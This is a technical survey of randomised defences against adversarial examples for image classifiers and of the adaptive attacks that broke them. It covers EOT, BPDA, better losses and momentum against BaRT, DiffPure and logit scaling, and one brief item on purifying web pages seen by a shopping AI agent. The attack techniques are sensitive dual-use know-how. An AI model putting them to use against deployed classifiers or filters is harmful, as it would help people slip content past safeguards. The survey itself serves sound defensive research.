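Guneet Dhillon, the first author of the pruning paper, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the re-testers, later found that this attack had targeted a weakened version of the defence. The re-testers had written their own implementation, which left out the averaging over forward passes. Dhillon and Carlini published the correction as *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020).

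Requiring ten errors in ten runs doesn't make up for the missing average. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 40% in every run, and the other 60% goes to a single wrong class that changes from run to run. Every run gives a wrong answer. But if the wrong answers are spread as evenly as possible across CIFAR-10's nine other classes, none of those classes averages more than 12% over the ten runs. The correct class still averages 40%, so the real defence would get the image right.

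Dhillon and Carlini found that the published attack was ineffective against the correct version. They then used BPDA in a new way and reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

In this defence the gradients exist but are too noisy to be useful. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had mentioned in a footnote that BPDA can improve noisy gradients too. The natural substitute for a pruned layer is the same layer without pruning, which gives a smooth gradient with no sampling noise. The last row of the 2018 table was already evidence that smooth gradients would work better.

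Stochastic activation pruning gives almost no protection against a good adaptive attack, so the count of six broken defences still stands. But the re-test's experiment on it was invalid. The 0% figure was measured on a defence that nobody had proposed, and averaging ten gradients was not enough to break the real one. For more than two and a half years, researchers who cited the re-test as proof that pruning fails were relying on this experiment.

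The correction matters for EOT in particular. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had credited it with three successes: random resizing and padding, the random transformations of Guo and colleagues, and stochastic activation pruning. The third was not a success. A tester who had implemented the defence correctly and then relied on EOT with ten samples might well have declared it robust. (In some other cases EOT later turned out to be unnecessary, because simpler attacks worked as well.)

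### How the mistake got through, and how it came out

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had taken three precautions, which they listed on a slide titled "Did we get it right?" for their ICML talk. They had reproduced the original claims using the designers' weaker attacks, shown their results to the designers, and published their code in case they were wrong anyway.

The first two did not catch the missing average. Reproducing a defence's robust accuracy under a weak attack is an imperfect check, since a weak attack can fail against a faulty copy as easily as against the real defence. On the second, the re-test's acknowledgements list designers of thermometer encoding, LID, the input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend who discussed their defences, but nobody from the pruning paper. The two groups may still have discussed the attack, but a conversation with the designers would have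 been the easiest way to learn about the averaging.

The designers' own code would also have helped, but when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote their paper, complete source code was available for only four of the defences: adversarial training, LID, the input transformations, and random resizing and padding. For the others they had to rely more on written descriptions, in which a sentence about averaging is easy to overlook. For PixelDefend they also replaced the designers' generative model with a newer one because a trained copy was available. This is another difference between the published defence and the one they tested, though there is no sign that it affected the result.

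Mistakes of this kind are hard for a re-tester to notice, because an attack that succeeds against an accidentally weakened copy of a defence gives the result the tester expected. If the copy were too strong, the attack would fail and the tester would investigate. Designers can miss a broken attack for a similar reason, since its failure is the result they hoped for. Because the re-test's code was released, other people could compare its version of the pruning defence with the paper that described it, and find the error without having to reconstruct the experiment from its reported accuracy.

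## 2019 to 2022: how strong an attack on a randomised defence must be

The correction to the pruning experiment showed that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's attack was ineffective against the real defence, although they had used ten gradient samples per step because ten seemed to give useful directions. Two studies from 2022 examined how strong such an attack has to be, and their answers seem to contradict each other. In one, a random defence kept 70.8% accuracy under a standard EOT attack but only 6.3% under a better attack. In the other, attacks with no averaging broke several defences that EOT was known for breaking.

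### The Barrage of Random Transforms

An obvious response to the re-test of 2018 was to add more randomness. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many image transformations that were weak defences individually. Each time the classifier receives an image, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) picks several of 25 transformations, chooses their settings at random and applies them in random order. One adds noise of a randomly chosen type, for example, while others blur the image, twist part of it into a whirlpool or reduce each colour to between 8 and 200 levels.

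Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of previous work, and tested perturbations of up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit. According to NVIDIA, whose processors ran the experiments, BaRT had a top-5 accuracy of 57.1% under attack, and no targeted attack succeeded once it applied ten transformations. A 24-fold improvement to 57.1% implies that the earlier accuracy was about 2.4%. The tests included BPDA, and EOT with up to 40 samples per step, so they were more thorough than most tests that designers had run before 2018.

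BaRT's designers also compared the gradient at each PGD step with the previous one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Its average size was 0.37 with one transformation but only 0.016 with ten, even though each gradient was averaged over 40 samples. The designers concluded that no single perturbation could work under so many different transformations. But very noisy gradients would also have low similarity. If the true gradient hardly changes between steps, a similarity of 0.016 implies sampling noise about eight times as large as the gradient. An attack that follows such noisy estimates can fail even if adversarial examples exist.

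### Gradients from an inaccurate copy

The first problem later researchers found in these tests was unrelated to averaging. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) built their own version of BaRT because its designers couldn't release their code, though the designers did help with details. They trained it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

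The 2019 attack had used BPDA with a small neural network trained to imitate each transformation. It computed gradients through these imitations even for transformations that have exact gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this with other ways to get the gradients, using 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a budget of 16/255:

| Source of the gradients | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 differentiable ones |
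|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| The identity for all of them | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks did worse than the identity, which ignores the transformations on the backward pass. Each of their output pixels can depend only on input pixels up to 11 places away, so they can't reproduce a crop, which may move pixels much further in an image 224 pixels wide. They had also learnt from untransformed photographs, but during the attack they often received pictures that other transformations had already altered. BaRT applies its transformations in a chain, so their gradients are multiplied together and one bad gradient can make the whole product inaccurate.

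### The average loss and the loss of the average

To study EOT without this complication, Sitawarin and colleagues assembled 33 transformations and replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth alternatives. An automatic search then tuned how often and how strongly each one applied, to make the defence as robust as possible. The defence averages the network's class probabilities over many random draws and answers with the highest. They tested it with a budget of 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

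| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| PGD with standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Their new attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

The new attack still averages over random draws from the defence. It differs from standard EOT in its loss, how it computes gradients through the network, and how it turns them into steps.

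The change of loss concerns the order of two operations. Let p(x′, θ) be the class probabilities when the defence draws the random values θ, and let L be the attacker's loss. Standard EOT maximises the average of the losses:

E_θ [ L(p(x′, θ)) ]

But the defence averages the probabilities before it decides, which suggests maximising the loss of the average instead:

L( E_θ [ p(x′, θ) ] )

The two objectives can rank images differently. In the earlier example of two equally likely views, one image gives the target class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives it 0.4 in both. The average of the logarithms is −2.31 for the first image and −0.92 for the second, so EOT ranks the second higher. The logarithm of the average is −0.69 for the first (log 0.5) and −0.92 for the second (log 0.4), so the other objective ranks the first higher. A defence that averages probabilities gives the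 target 0.5 for the first image and 0.4 for the second. If the rest of the probability goes to the correct class, the target ties with it on the first image and loses by 0.4 to 0.6 on the second.

In an untargeted attack, which Sitawarin and colleagues used here, the usual loss is −log of the correct class's probability, and the preference reverses. Suppose one image gives the correct class a probability of 0.0001 in one view and 0.9 in the other, while a second image gives it 0.4 in both. The average loss is 4.66 for the first image and 0.92 for the second, so EOT favours the first. But the correct class's average probability is 0.45 on the first image and 0.40 on the second, so the second is closer to fooling the defence. EOT can raise the average loss by further lowering the correct class's probability in a view that is already misclassified, which hardly changes the average probability.

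Sitawarin and colleagues got better results by averaging the logits over the draws and maximising the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. This loss doesn't flatten out as probabilities approach 0 or 1. When the same wrong class has the highest wrong logit in every draw, the loss is linear in the logits, so the average of the losses equals the loss of the average logits.

### Gradient variance

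Gradients from different random draws disagree. The first two changes make them agree more closely, while the third reduces the effect of the disagreement that remains. Gradient variance measures this disagreement, as the average squared distance between one draw's gradient and the true average gradient. For a smooth problem with a single peak, the error after T steps of a well-tuned gradient method is at most of the order of

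1/T + σ/√T

where σ² is a bound on the variance. With exact gradients, the second term is zero and the error falls quickly. With noisy ones, the second term soon dominates, and halving it takes either four times as many steps or a quarter of the variance. An attack on a neural network isn't a problem with a single peak, so the formula is only a guide. But in the experiments, standard EOT had the highest variance of the losses compared and was the weakest attack, while the linear loss had the lowest.

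The second change applies to residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. A gradient can therefore travel back through the block or around it, and the attack halves the part that goes through. Sitawarin and colleagues borrowed this technique from transfer attacks because an attack on a random defence resembles a transfer attack, in that it uses some random versions of the network and must fool others. Of the four transfer-attack techniques they tried, only this one helped in every setting.

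The third change is momentum, which moves the image along a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one alone. Random errors partly cancel in the total, so the attack averages over steps as well as over samples. The best amount of momentum varied between settings, so the attack uses AggMo, a method that combines six running totals that discount older gradients at different rates.

Results with some of the changes removed suggest that momentum mattered most:

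| Attack on Imagenette | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard EOT | about 70% |
| New loss and gradient adjustment, no momentum | 51% |
| AggMo only | 23% |
| All three changes | 6% |

Even with all three, accuracy kept falling for more than 1,000 steps. A tester who stopped after 40 steps, as in the BaRT experiment, would have overestimated this defence with any of these attacks.

How much the new attack improves on standard EOT depends on the defence. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by only 4 points more. The Imagenette result shows that standard EOT can miss nearly all of a defence's weakness, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

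AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, did worse than plain EOT on both datasets. It usually stops working on an image after the first misclassification. That is enough against an ordinary network, which will misclassify the same image again, but a random defence may classify it correctly on the next draw. Sitawarin and colleagues also scored the attack more generously, counting an image as broken if the defence misclassified it even once during the attack, and accuracy on Imagenette was still 77.3%. AutoAttack has a special mode for random defences, with 20 samples per step, but it barely lowered accuracy, from 89.0% to 88.6%.

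The tuned defence was also weaker than adversarial training without any randomness. A network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 37.1% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.3% and 29.9% for the random transformations. Combining the two approaches gave 8.7% and 41.3%. The combined training used only 50 steps of the new attack per image, and Sitawarin and colleagues attribute its poor result on Imagenette to adversarial examples that were too weak to learn from.

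### When one sample per step is enough

While Sitawarin and colleagues were strengthening EOT, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether earlier attacks had needed it. They began with a defence that rotates each image by a random angle between −90° and 90°. With a budget of 8/255, they attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in two ways, each using 50 gradient computations per image:

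| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 5 samples each | 100% | 99.0% |
| 50 steps, 1 sample each | 100% | 99.0% |

Averaging made no difference here, even though the defence chooses from a wide and continuous range of angles. They then repeated five attacks from the research literature, using the original attackers' code but taking only one sample per step:

| Defence | EOT attack (steps × samples) | Success | Steps with one sample | Success |
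|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% (probably invalid) |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| A detector that adds noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The pruning result is doubtful. According to the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, the test reused the setting of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, whose code contained an error described in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. The 100% for the EOT attack also suggests that the error was still there, because that attack fails against the real defence. The row therefore provides no evidence about the real defence.

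The k-winners-take-all defence isn't random either. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so the network's predictions jump as the input changes, and the original attackers averaged gradients at random nearby points to smooth out the jumps. The case is good for the three random defences left in the table. The most striking result is for random resizing and padding, which EOT had broken with 30,000 gradient computations per image, although 200 were enough.

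Gao and colleagues write that a standard attack does as well as EOT if it takes more, smaller steps, but they made both changes only in the last two rows. For random crops, they used the same number of steps, each a hundredth of the size. For random resizing, they used fewer steps of the same size.

A single pixel shows why smaller steps can replace averaging. Suppose its slope is positive in 60% of draws and negative in the rest, and the budget is 8 brightness levels either way. If the attacker moves the pixel by 2 after each draw, it will settle around 4.5 above its original value on average, because wrong moves keep pushing it back. With moves of 0.5, the average is about 7 because each wrong move pushes it back less, though the pixel needs more moves to get there.

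This works only if most draws have the same sign as the average slope. In the earlier example, the pixel had a slope of +3 in one setting and −0.5 in three others, so smaller steps would only make it more likely to reach the wrong end of its range.

Gao and colleagues used randomised smoothing to test the effect of more randomness. This defence adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. At σ = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, PGD with one sample did well if it ran for more steps. At σ = 0.5, a targeted attack that averaged ten samples at each of 100 steps succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one sample, although both attacks compute 1,000 gradients. For a fixed number of steps, extra samples helped in most settings.

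The amount of randomness largely explains why the two studies' results differ. When a defence changes the image in one simple way, most random draws give the same direction for changing a pixel, and a PGD attack can approximate the average gradient over many steps. The tuned defence on Imagenette applied a series of different transformations, so its gradients varied much more. Sampling at each step was no longer enough, and the attacker also had to choose a loss with lower variance and carry information from one step to the next. The number of possible random settings is a poor guide to how much the gradients vary, since even a simple transformation like rotation has infinitely many.

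Gao and colleagues advise testers to tune a standard attack before trying anything more elaborate, so that they find the weakest attack that works. This is a good way to learn why a defence fails. But the Imagenette result is a reason to doubt that a defence is robust just because a standard attack or standard EOT fails against it.

### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

More randomness makes the attack harder, but it also makes classification harder, so designers usually train the network on randomly transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes most of the protection. They call a classifier F invariant to a transformation t if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input and every random setting. An attacker facing such a classifier can ignore the transformation, because the output is the same without it.

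They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. The two classes, −1 and +1, are equally common, and the inputs in each are normally distributed around the class's value with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier outputs the sign of the input. The attacker can move an input by up to ε, here 0.5.

The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1 to each input. This shifts the inputs to the right, so the classifier gets half of the −1 class wrong. Retraining moves the boundary from 0 to 1, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. The defender then repeats the process many times and takes a majority vote. This cancels the noise, so the answer is again the sign of the original input.

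Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, it comes to

- Φ(0.5) / Φ(1) = 0.691 / 0.841 = 0.822 for the undefended classifier
- [Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2)] / [Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)] = 1.217 / 1.421 = 0.857 with noise
- Φ(0.5/√2) / Φ(1/√2) = 0.638 / 0.760 = 0.839 after retraining
- 0.822 again after the majority vote

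The √2 appears because the variance of the noise adds to the variance of the inputs. Each repair that improves the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs also removes some of the robustness the noise had added.

This definition leaves out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, so the share of all inputs that remain correct under attack gives a different picture:

| Classifier | Correct with no attack | Of those, still correct under attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
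|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| With noise | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

By the last column, the noise never helped. It made the classifier misclassify many inputs near the boundary, whose classification an attacker could have changed anyway, and this left an easier set for measuring robustness. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that the apparent robustness of these defences results from errors that the randomness introduces.

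They found the same pattern in real networks. On Imagenette, they tested BaRT with up to six transformations, before and after training the network on transformed images. Training raised accuracy on ordinary images above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Adding noise gave a similar but less extreme result. With strong noise, a targeted attack hardly ever worked before such training and worked much more often after it.

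Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off only for their one-dimensional example, and real networks follow it only partly. The random defence that Sitawarin and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 kept 29.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for a network with ordinary training. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a post about their work, Gao and colleagues write that they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers, but they think it hinders black-box attackers who can make only a few queries.

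### Attackers who try again

An attacker can also exploit a random defence without using gradients. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If the defence classifies the image correctly with probability p on each run, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. For p = 0.99 and N = 100, this is about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of success.

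If the defender fixes the random seed, the program uses the same "random" values every time, so a repeated image always gets the same answer. The fixed and random versions have the same average accuracy on a single attempt, but the random version does worse after several. Lucas and colleagues confirmed this for randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, even when each answer came from a vote over 100 noisy copies. The weakness matters most when an attacker can easily make many queries and needs only one success, such as when someone tries to get a banned picture past a filter.

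Lucas and colleagues ran PGD against fixed-seed versions of three randomised defences. Fixing the seed helped the attack less than one might expect, given that an attacker who knows the seed can compute exact gradients. Randomised smoothing was about equally robust either way once it used five or more noisy copies. A defence based on an energy function, a learnt score of how realistic an image is, also gave nearly identical results either way. The third defence, which removes noise with a diffusion model, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed seed, compared with 88% in its random form, but the difference disappeared when it rotated between three seeds. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from parts of the defences other than randomness, though the 21 points lost with a single seed are a considerable exception.

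Fixing the seed also makes testing easier, because the tester can check for adversarial examples by brute force. Lucas and colleagues take a slice of one to six dimensions from the space around an image and try points on a regular grid. If the grid search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses in the same slice, the gradients are probably misleading. In their test on k-winners-take-all, the grid search broke 95% of the images that at least one method could break, while PGD broke 63% from one starting point and 91% from 20. On an undefended network, PGD broke all such images from ten starting points.

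### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing differs from the other random defences because its noise supports a mathematical proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often when the image has random noise:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c)

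where η is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Suppose f gives the most common class with probability p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

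For two classes, the proof asks which classifier would be easiest to attack, given only that it returns class A for 90% of the noisy copies. The answer is a linear one, whose boundary lies at right angles to the attacker's change δ. Against this classifier, δ lowers the probability of class A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

A change of length 0.5 lowers it from 90% to Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%, and A still wins the vote. At a length of 0.64 it reaches 50%. Any other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the proof does not depend on how the network works or which attack someone uses. The method therefore gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which no attack can provide.

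Cohen and colleagues also show that smoothing a linear classifier leaves it unchanged. This is why the vote in Gao and colleagues' example only restored the undefended classifier. Neural networks aren't linear, so smoothing can move their decision boundaries and make them more robust.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. In the main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They trained the underlying network on noisy images, because an ordinary network would recognise few of them. On 500 ImageNet images, they obtained these results:

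| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Correct, with no attack | Correct, with a proof up to this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A larger radius requires more noise, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the sampling limit caps the radius at about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. (The paper's own summary pairs the radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5, which this limit rules out, so the 19% must belong to the classifier with σ = 1.)

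The guarantee applies to the ideal classifier g, but a working system can only estimate g's answer. With few samples, the vote may be too close to give a reliable answer, and the program then declines to answer. At σ = 0.25, it did so for 12% of ordinary images with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by making a change just inside the proven radius that brings the vote close to a tie, so that the program often gives no answer. The proof also requires fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues point out that it no longer holds if the defender fixes the random seed and the attacker knows that seed.

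The formula covers only changes up to a given ℓ2 distance, and the proven distances are small compared with the budgets in most attacks. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each. An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel image by that amount. The ℓ2 distance is then about 12, four times the largest radius in the table.

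## 2022 to 2026: generative cleaning of inputs and newer randomised defences

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image, as randomised smoothing does, but then removes the noise before an ordinary network classifies the result. Weili Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had already used generative models to clean images, but they did poorly under adaptive attack. Nie and colleagues reported 71.29% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, about what the best adversarially trained networks had reached by 2023.

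### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure uses an existing diffusion model, which removes noise in many small stages, and works in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image over a chosen number of stages, t*.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise again.
3. Classify the cleaned image with an ordinary network.

Each noising stage shrinks the image slightly and adds a little noise z:

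x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · z

In a common schedule, β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 stages. After the first 100 stages, the result is about 0.95 times the original image plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change the attacker can make to any pixel. The diffusion model estimates the image beneath the noise, and it tends to fill in what unaltered photographs normally contain.

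The noise hides real detail too, so t* can't be very large. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied t* from 30 to 300 stages. As t* increased, accuracy on ordinary images fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until 200 stages and then fell.

DiffPure is hard to attack partly because it is random. It draws new noise on every run, and in its usual form the cleaning stages add more, so an attacker needs EOT. The gradient also has to pass back through every cleaning stage. Backpropagation normally stores the network's internal values at each stage, which takes so much memory that Lee and Kim could fit only 20 stages into 40 GB.

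BPDA avoids differentiating through the cleaning by treating it as the identity when computing gradients, and most designers of such defences had considered it the strongest attack available. Nie and colleagues computed the gradient through the cleaning with the adjoint method, which treats the cleaning as a differential equation. The method solves a second equation backwards and reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant however long the cleaning takes. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurately the solver reconstructs those images.

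### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a shorter copy of the defence. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large stages or many small ones, so an attacker can compute gradients through about five stages and then test the image on the full defence. Their attack took 200 PGD steps with 20 random samples each. These are the results for DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with the same classifier and a budget of 8/255 throughout:

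| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.1% |
| BPDA with EOT | The identity | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT | The adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | Backpropagation through the shorter copy | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT | Backpropagation through the shorter copy | 46.8% |

PGD with EOT was far more effective once it had better gradients, so averaging alone was not enough. AutoAttack was less effective than PGD with EOT against a randomised defence, as it had been against the random transformations of 2022.

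The same attack showed that a supposed improvement in GDMP, a related defence, was harmful. GDMP guides the cleaning so that the result stays similar to the input. Under BPDA, its accuracy was 75.2% without guidance, 75.6% with one kind and 74.0% with another, so guidance seemed to make no difference. Under PGD with better gradients, accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, and 24.1% and 6.9% with the same two kinds. Guidance probably preserves some of the attacker's changes, because the input contains them.

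Purification also weakened a network that was already robust. One adversarially trained classifier kept 69.0% accuracy on its own, 58.2% behind a purifier with 100 noising stages and 53.0% behind one with 200. Nie and colleagues had found that combining purification with adversarial training helped, but they had tested the combination with adjoint gradients.

Lee and Kim then designed a stronger purifier, which cleans each image eight times, starting with little noise, and averages ten runs. It kept 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.0% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size in their comparison. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the purifier scored slightly higher, with 42.2% against 39.1%. However, they attacked the purifier there with only 20 PGD steps instead of 200, so its ImageNet figure is more likely to be too high.

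Later attacks also solved the memory problem for the full defence. The attacker stores only the small images passed between stages, and recomputes the network's internal values a few stages at a time during the backward pass. The recomputation must reuse the same random noise, or the gradient will be for a different run. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced a segment-by-segment method of this kind. It also added a loss that pushes the intermediate images off course. This loss worked better when applied throughout the cleaning than only at the start or end.

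*ADBM* (2024) combined full gradients with many EOT samples and many attack steps. This lowered the estimated robust accuracy of DiffPure with a larger classifier to 45.83%, from the 71.29% originally reported and the 51.13% measured by Lee and Kim. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored almost the same under 20 steps of PGD in 2017. DiffPure does protect an ordinary network that would otherwise score close to zero, but the re-tests lowered its reported robust accuracy by more than a third.

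Some newer purifiers make the gradient harder still, because they clean an image by running an optimisation of their own. Suppose one cleaning step changes a pixel x to

g(x) = x − η · U′(x)

where U is a score that the defence tries to lower and η is the step size. The slope of this step is 1 − η · U″(x), which contains a second derivative. If the attacker's program treats U′(x) as a constant, it gets a slope of 1. When η · U″(x) is 1.5, the true slope is −0.5, so the program would move the pixel the wrong way. *TARO*, which proposes a defence of this type, found that a reliable adaptive test has to keep these higher-order terms.

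### One run or many

A randomised defence can also look weaker than it is. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) cleaned images with 1,500 small random steps guided by an energy function, which scores how realistic an image is. For many images, the predicted label varied between runs when they averaged about ten samples, but was consistently correct when they averaged about 150. A test that scores such an image on one run, or on the 10 to 30 samples that the attack uses, may count a chance error as a successful attack.

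Their solution was to define the defence by its average. With T for the random cleaning and f for the classifier's logits, the defended classifier is

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

EOT attacks this quantity. F isn't random, although a program can only estimate it. Using the average over 150 runs as its answer, their defence kept 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That figure may be too high, because the attack used BPDA with the identity, which greatly overestimated the robustness of the purifiers that Lee and Kim re-tested.

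The right way to score an image depends on how the system will be used. Suppose cleaning leads to the correct label in 90% of runs on one attacked image. A system that answers after one run fails on that image one time in ten, and an attacker can resubmit the image until it fails. If the system instead takes a vote over 150 runs, it almost never fails.

Lee and Kim tested how averaging affects diffusion purifiers. With 200 noising stages, averaging 40 runs raised accuracy on ordinary images by 8.2 points but left robust accuracy about the same. Averaging removed chance errors on ordinary images but did little to reduce the errors that the attack caused.

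In *DiffBreak* (2025), Andre Kassis and colleagues criticised the gradients used in earlier tests and the practice of scoring a single random purification. According to *TARO*, they also defeated standard diffusion purification with low-frequency changes, which are broad shifts in colour or brightness. Random noise hides broad shifts less well than fine patterns, because the noise averages out over many pixels. Noise of 0.32 per pixel averages out to about 0.04 over a block of 8 by 8 pixels, which is less than a uniform shift of 0.063. A measure of visual similarity guided these attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable with those at a fixed budget of 8/255.

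*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied both kinds of change to the full-size web pages that an AI agent sees when shopping. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, one purifier kept 87.5% accuracy on a sample of 60. Estimating from each page how much noise to add, or where to add it, gave no more robustness than using a single noise level for the whole page. An attacker who knew the defence removed most of the robustness of two simpler methods, JPEG compression and added noise. This attack averaged over only two noise draws per step. Its success against these methods is still convincing, but a defence that survived it would need a stronger test.

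### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a randomised defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which doesn't use a generative model. It gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. Attacks on it produced changes that looked to people like the target class. This seemed good evidence that the gradients were meaningful and the robustness was real.

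Jie Zhang and colleagues found sharp spikes in the defence's loss surface and traced its severe gradient masking to both its randomness and its rule for combining predictions. At a budget of 8/255, the defence had appeared to keep 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Their adaptive attack reduced both figures to below 15%. Gradients that produce recognisable pictures can therefore still be unreliable for finding the nearest adversarial example.

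### Attackers who see only the scores

Several defences from 2026 are meant to stop only black-box attackers who read the model's scores. They change the reported scores but not the predicted label. A white-box attacker could ignore them and attack the network directly, and an attacker who uses only the labels would be unaffected. A fair test is whether they stop attacks that rely on scores.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random number m for every query. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 2 logits. With m = 0.5, its reported probability is 73%. The attacker then changes the image in a way that cuts the lead to 1.8, but this time m is 5 and the reported probability rises to 99.99%, so the attacker discards the change.

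They tested this with the Square attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that seem to help. The EOT version submits each image k times and averages the scores. These are its success rates on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps:

| Queries averaged per image (k) | m between 0.5 and 10 | m between 0.5 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% |
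| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% |

The paper's main text gives results only up to k = 10, where the defence seems to resist averaging well, and an appendix gives results for larger k. At k = 100, successful attacks took about 2,000 to 2,200 queries on average, well within the 10,000 that Dashtbani and colleagues allow. Their defence still did better than three other random defences, which the attack broke in about 84% of cases. They acknowledge that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness.

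An attacker who knows the defence may be able to avoid averaging by using a ratio of differences between logits. If the logits are 6, 4 and 1, the ratio (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) is 0.4 for any m, because m multiplies both differences. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the leading class loses its lead, so an attacker could try to lower it instead of the reported score. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the system returns the scaled logits, which are enough to calculate the ratio. Averaging is the only adaptive attack they report against their defence.

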